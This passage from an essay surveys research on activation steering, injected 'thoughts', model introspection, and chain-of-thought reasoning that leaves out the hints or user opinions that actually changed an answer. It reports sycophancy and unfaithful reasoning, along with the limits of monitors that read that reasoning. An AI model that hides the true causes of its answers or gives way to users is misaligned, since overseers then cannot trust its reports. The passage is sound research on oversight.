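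Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, looked for such changes inside the model. They asked factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and added text that favoured a wrong answer, such as New York. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a separate run with a neutral prompt that made the model describe them in words. They counted how often "Paris" and "New York" appeared in these descriptions and subtracted New York's share from Paris's, so a positive result means Paris was more prominent.

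The table gives the median results for two models, with Paris and New York standing in for all the pairs of answers.

| Text given with the question | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The capital of France is New York | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The same claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same claim, from Encyclopaedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
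| The same claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Mentioning New York had a small effect, and claiming that it was the capital had a much larger one, so the models were responding to the sentence's meaning as well as its words. The encyclopaedia also influenced them more than the Reddit post did, but this difference was only about a quarter as large as the difference between claiming and mentioning. So the content of a statement seems to affect these models more than its source does, as it did with the far smaller models that were swayed by the dog.

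This internal measure also can't be used to distinguish the influence of text from that of steering. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned. Depending on the model and task, this moved the model's preference towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. If the activations show a shift from Paris towards New York, the cause might be a false encyclopaedia entry, or a researcher might have added an activation that encodes New York.

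### Asking a model whether someone interfered

Perhaps the model itself can tell the difference. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models. To find a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when asking it to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. On some trials, Lindsey injected the vector while the model read the question and answered it.

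A trial counted as a success only if the model reported and identified an injected thought before mentioning the word for any other reason. Otherwise the model might have noticed that it was writing about bread, for example, and inferred the injection from its own text, as an onlooker could. Lindsey requires the influence on the report to be internal, so it can't pass through text the model has produced. This is much like Tucker's requirement, if the model's own words are treated as outside the subject.

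Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models reported one. In this experiment, a report of interference is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is only weak evidence against one. If someone injects a thought in half of all conversations, and the model reports a fifth of these injections without false alarms, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 44 per cent. Detection would be harder in ordinary conversations, where nobody tells the model what to look for. When Opus 4.1 was simply asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

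In another of Lindsey's experiments, a model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the experimenter wrote the reply for it. If the reply was an unrelated word, such as "bread", and the experimenter asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into the activations that preceded the reply, the model more often said it had meant the word, and it made up a story about why bread had come to mind. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect.

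This is good evidence that the model draws on its earlier states when it reports whether it meant what it said. But it also shows that these reports are a poor way to detect steering, because the experimenter supplied both the word and the apparent intention to say it, and the model reported both as its own. Like Ruth after the hypnotist implanted a memory of a sign, the model could check its state but not where the state had come from.

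Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment on two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected an injection on 53.9 per cent of trials but named the concept on only 13.9 per cent. The figures for Llama were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Neither model gave a false positive on the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. When Qwen named a wrong concept, the word was "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time.

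The researchers suggest that models detect something unusual, but not what it is, and then guess. Wrong guesses came early in the answer, around the twelfth word, while correct ones often came much later, which would fit the vector gradually steering the text towards its concept. When the researchers stopped the injection before the answer began, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less. Correct answers may therefore result more from the vector steering the text than from the model identifying the injected concept.

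Some detections may also come from a tendency to answer yes. In one setting where Qwen did well, it also reported 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report injections into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald think real detection remains at the layers where these false reports were rarer, because there Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than hands or other absurd things.

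Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models can distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their prompt. They compared trials with an injected concept, trials with no change, and trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. The prompt trials did not alter activations directly, so a model that can examine its own states should distinguish them from injections. When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B reported injected thoughts on both injection and prompt trials. When altered text was also a possible answer, it performed near chance and tended to choose the injected thought. Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened, and it could not distinguish injections from altered prompts either.

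The researchers conclude that models may be detecting odd situations in general. They could not test the Claude models with injections, since only Anthropic can alter those models' activations, and newer models might do better. The tested models' answers also changed with the wording of the prompt, so some failures may be due to confusion about the task. Still, no model in this study could identify whether an influence had reached it through text or through its activations.

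The same critique covers another experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who asked models to predict how prominent each answer, such as Paris or New York, would be in their own activations. The models chose the right one of three levels 42 to 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well given only the names in the question, so a model could succeed without examining its own activations. In a revised version of their paper, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues added a comparison in which each model predicted its own levels better than the other model's, which makes it less likely that the names alone explain the results. But even an exact measurement of how strongly a model represented New York would not by itself show whether the model had read about New York or someone had injected the representation.

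### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning does not always mention what influenced its answer. Researchers usually test this by planting a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that in a 2025 study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young ran similar tests on 12 open models, whose rates ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. The average was 53.9 per cent for hints that tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with an opinion mentioned in the prompt.

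These figures depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The figures also depend on whether one reads the reasoning or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8 per cent neither mentioned it. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two thirds of the cases.

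The largest recent test concerns models that look things up for a user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) gave 15 open models cues about what a user would prefer, for example that the user was an expert or leaned towards one side of an ethical question. Each cue was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the preference, and it came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a search of the user's files. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, not just a passing mention.

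All 15 models recorded this decision more often when the sign was a plain summary than when it was raw material, and more often when it came in the user's message than from a tool. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, although the text of the sign was identical. Instructing the models to say where each piece of information came from did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring between message and tool for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models left out more of what the user had told them.

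Each question had two sides, and the researchers favoured each side equally often, so a model that ignored the signs would still agree with about half of them whenever it took a side. Answers agreed with the sign 43 to 58 per cent of the time. Some of this agreement is probably coincidence, and when it is, reasoning that doesn't mention the sign is accurate. Signs from tools may also have changed fewer answers, which would explain part of the gap.

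Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored. Given one tailored answer and one untailored one, it would score the tailored one higher 71 to 73 per cent of the time. Showing it the reasoning as well as the answer raised this by less than 2 percentage points, so most of what it could detect was already visible in the answer.

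*Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026), a smaller study, has a starker result. Users told the open models Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 what they thought the answer was. Among 109 reasoning texts in which a model gave in to the user on questions of knowledge, a keyword search flagged two as mentioning the user's opinion, but neither did. The search can miss paraphrases, and nine of the stored texts were incomplete, but the rate of such mentions must still be very low.

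Reasoning did make Tulu 3 less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, especially in arithmetic. At one stage of its training, it did so on 90 per cent of arithmetic questions when it answered immediately and 1 per cent when it reasoned first. On knowledge questions, the rate fell only from 96 to 65 per cent. Working out a sum gives the model its own reason for an answer, which can outweigh the user's opinion. Thinking longer about a fact it only partly remembers gives it much less to weigh against that opinion.

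These gaps also appear without planted hints. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's fame. The researchers check such explanations by changing the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. They list this as a case where the reasoning leaves out the real cause.

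The omissions show that the stated reasons may not be the ones the answer is based on, but they do not prove that the omitted cause worked as steering. A user's opinion can be a good reason for an answer, and a person who relies on a friend's advice may not mention the friend when she explains her decision. Mentioning a cause does not prove that the model reasoned well either, as the sentence about the dog shows.

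### Locating a cause and testing a reason

Suppose the model at the museum advises a visitor to come tomorrow. Its context may include a notice that the museum is closed today, an engineer may have added the vector described earlier, or training may have left the model with a tendency to say this. The table gives the expected result of each test if only one of these causes were at work.

| Test | Notice in the context | Vector added while it runs | Tendency from training |
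|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again without the notice | Advice changes | Advice stays | Advice stays |
| Ask again without the vector | Advice stays | Advice changes | Advice stays |
| Look for activations that no prompt could produce | None | Some | None |
| Ask whether anyone has interfered | Probably a denial | Occasionally a correct report | Untested in these studies |
| Read the reasoning | May omit the notice | May give an invented reason | May give an invented reason |
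| Show it a photograph of the open doors | Advice should change | Advice may stay | Depends on the tendency |

The first three tests locate the cause, and anyone who can run them hardly needs the model's own account. But they can't show whether the cause worked as a reason. If removing the notice changes the advice, the model may have understood the notice, or it may have responded to a trigger phrase that training had linked to the advice. To find out which, an experimenter has to change how good the reasons are, for instance by presenting the notice as last year's or by showing the model the photograph of the open doors. If the advice is still "come tomorrow", the model is not treating the notice as evidence about today, even though the influence came as text. By the same test, a steered model that drops its advice when it is shown the open doors is responding to evidence.

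An experimenter can start many copies of the model from the same conversation and change one thing in each, which nobody can do with Willy beside his stream. The visitor can show the model the photograph, though she can't remove the vector or read the activations.
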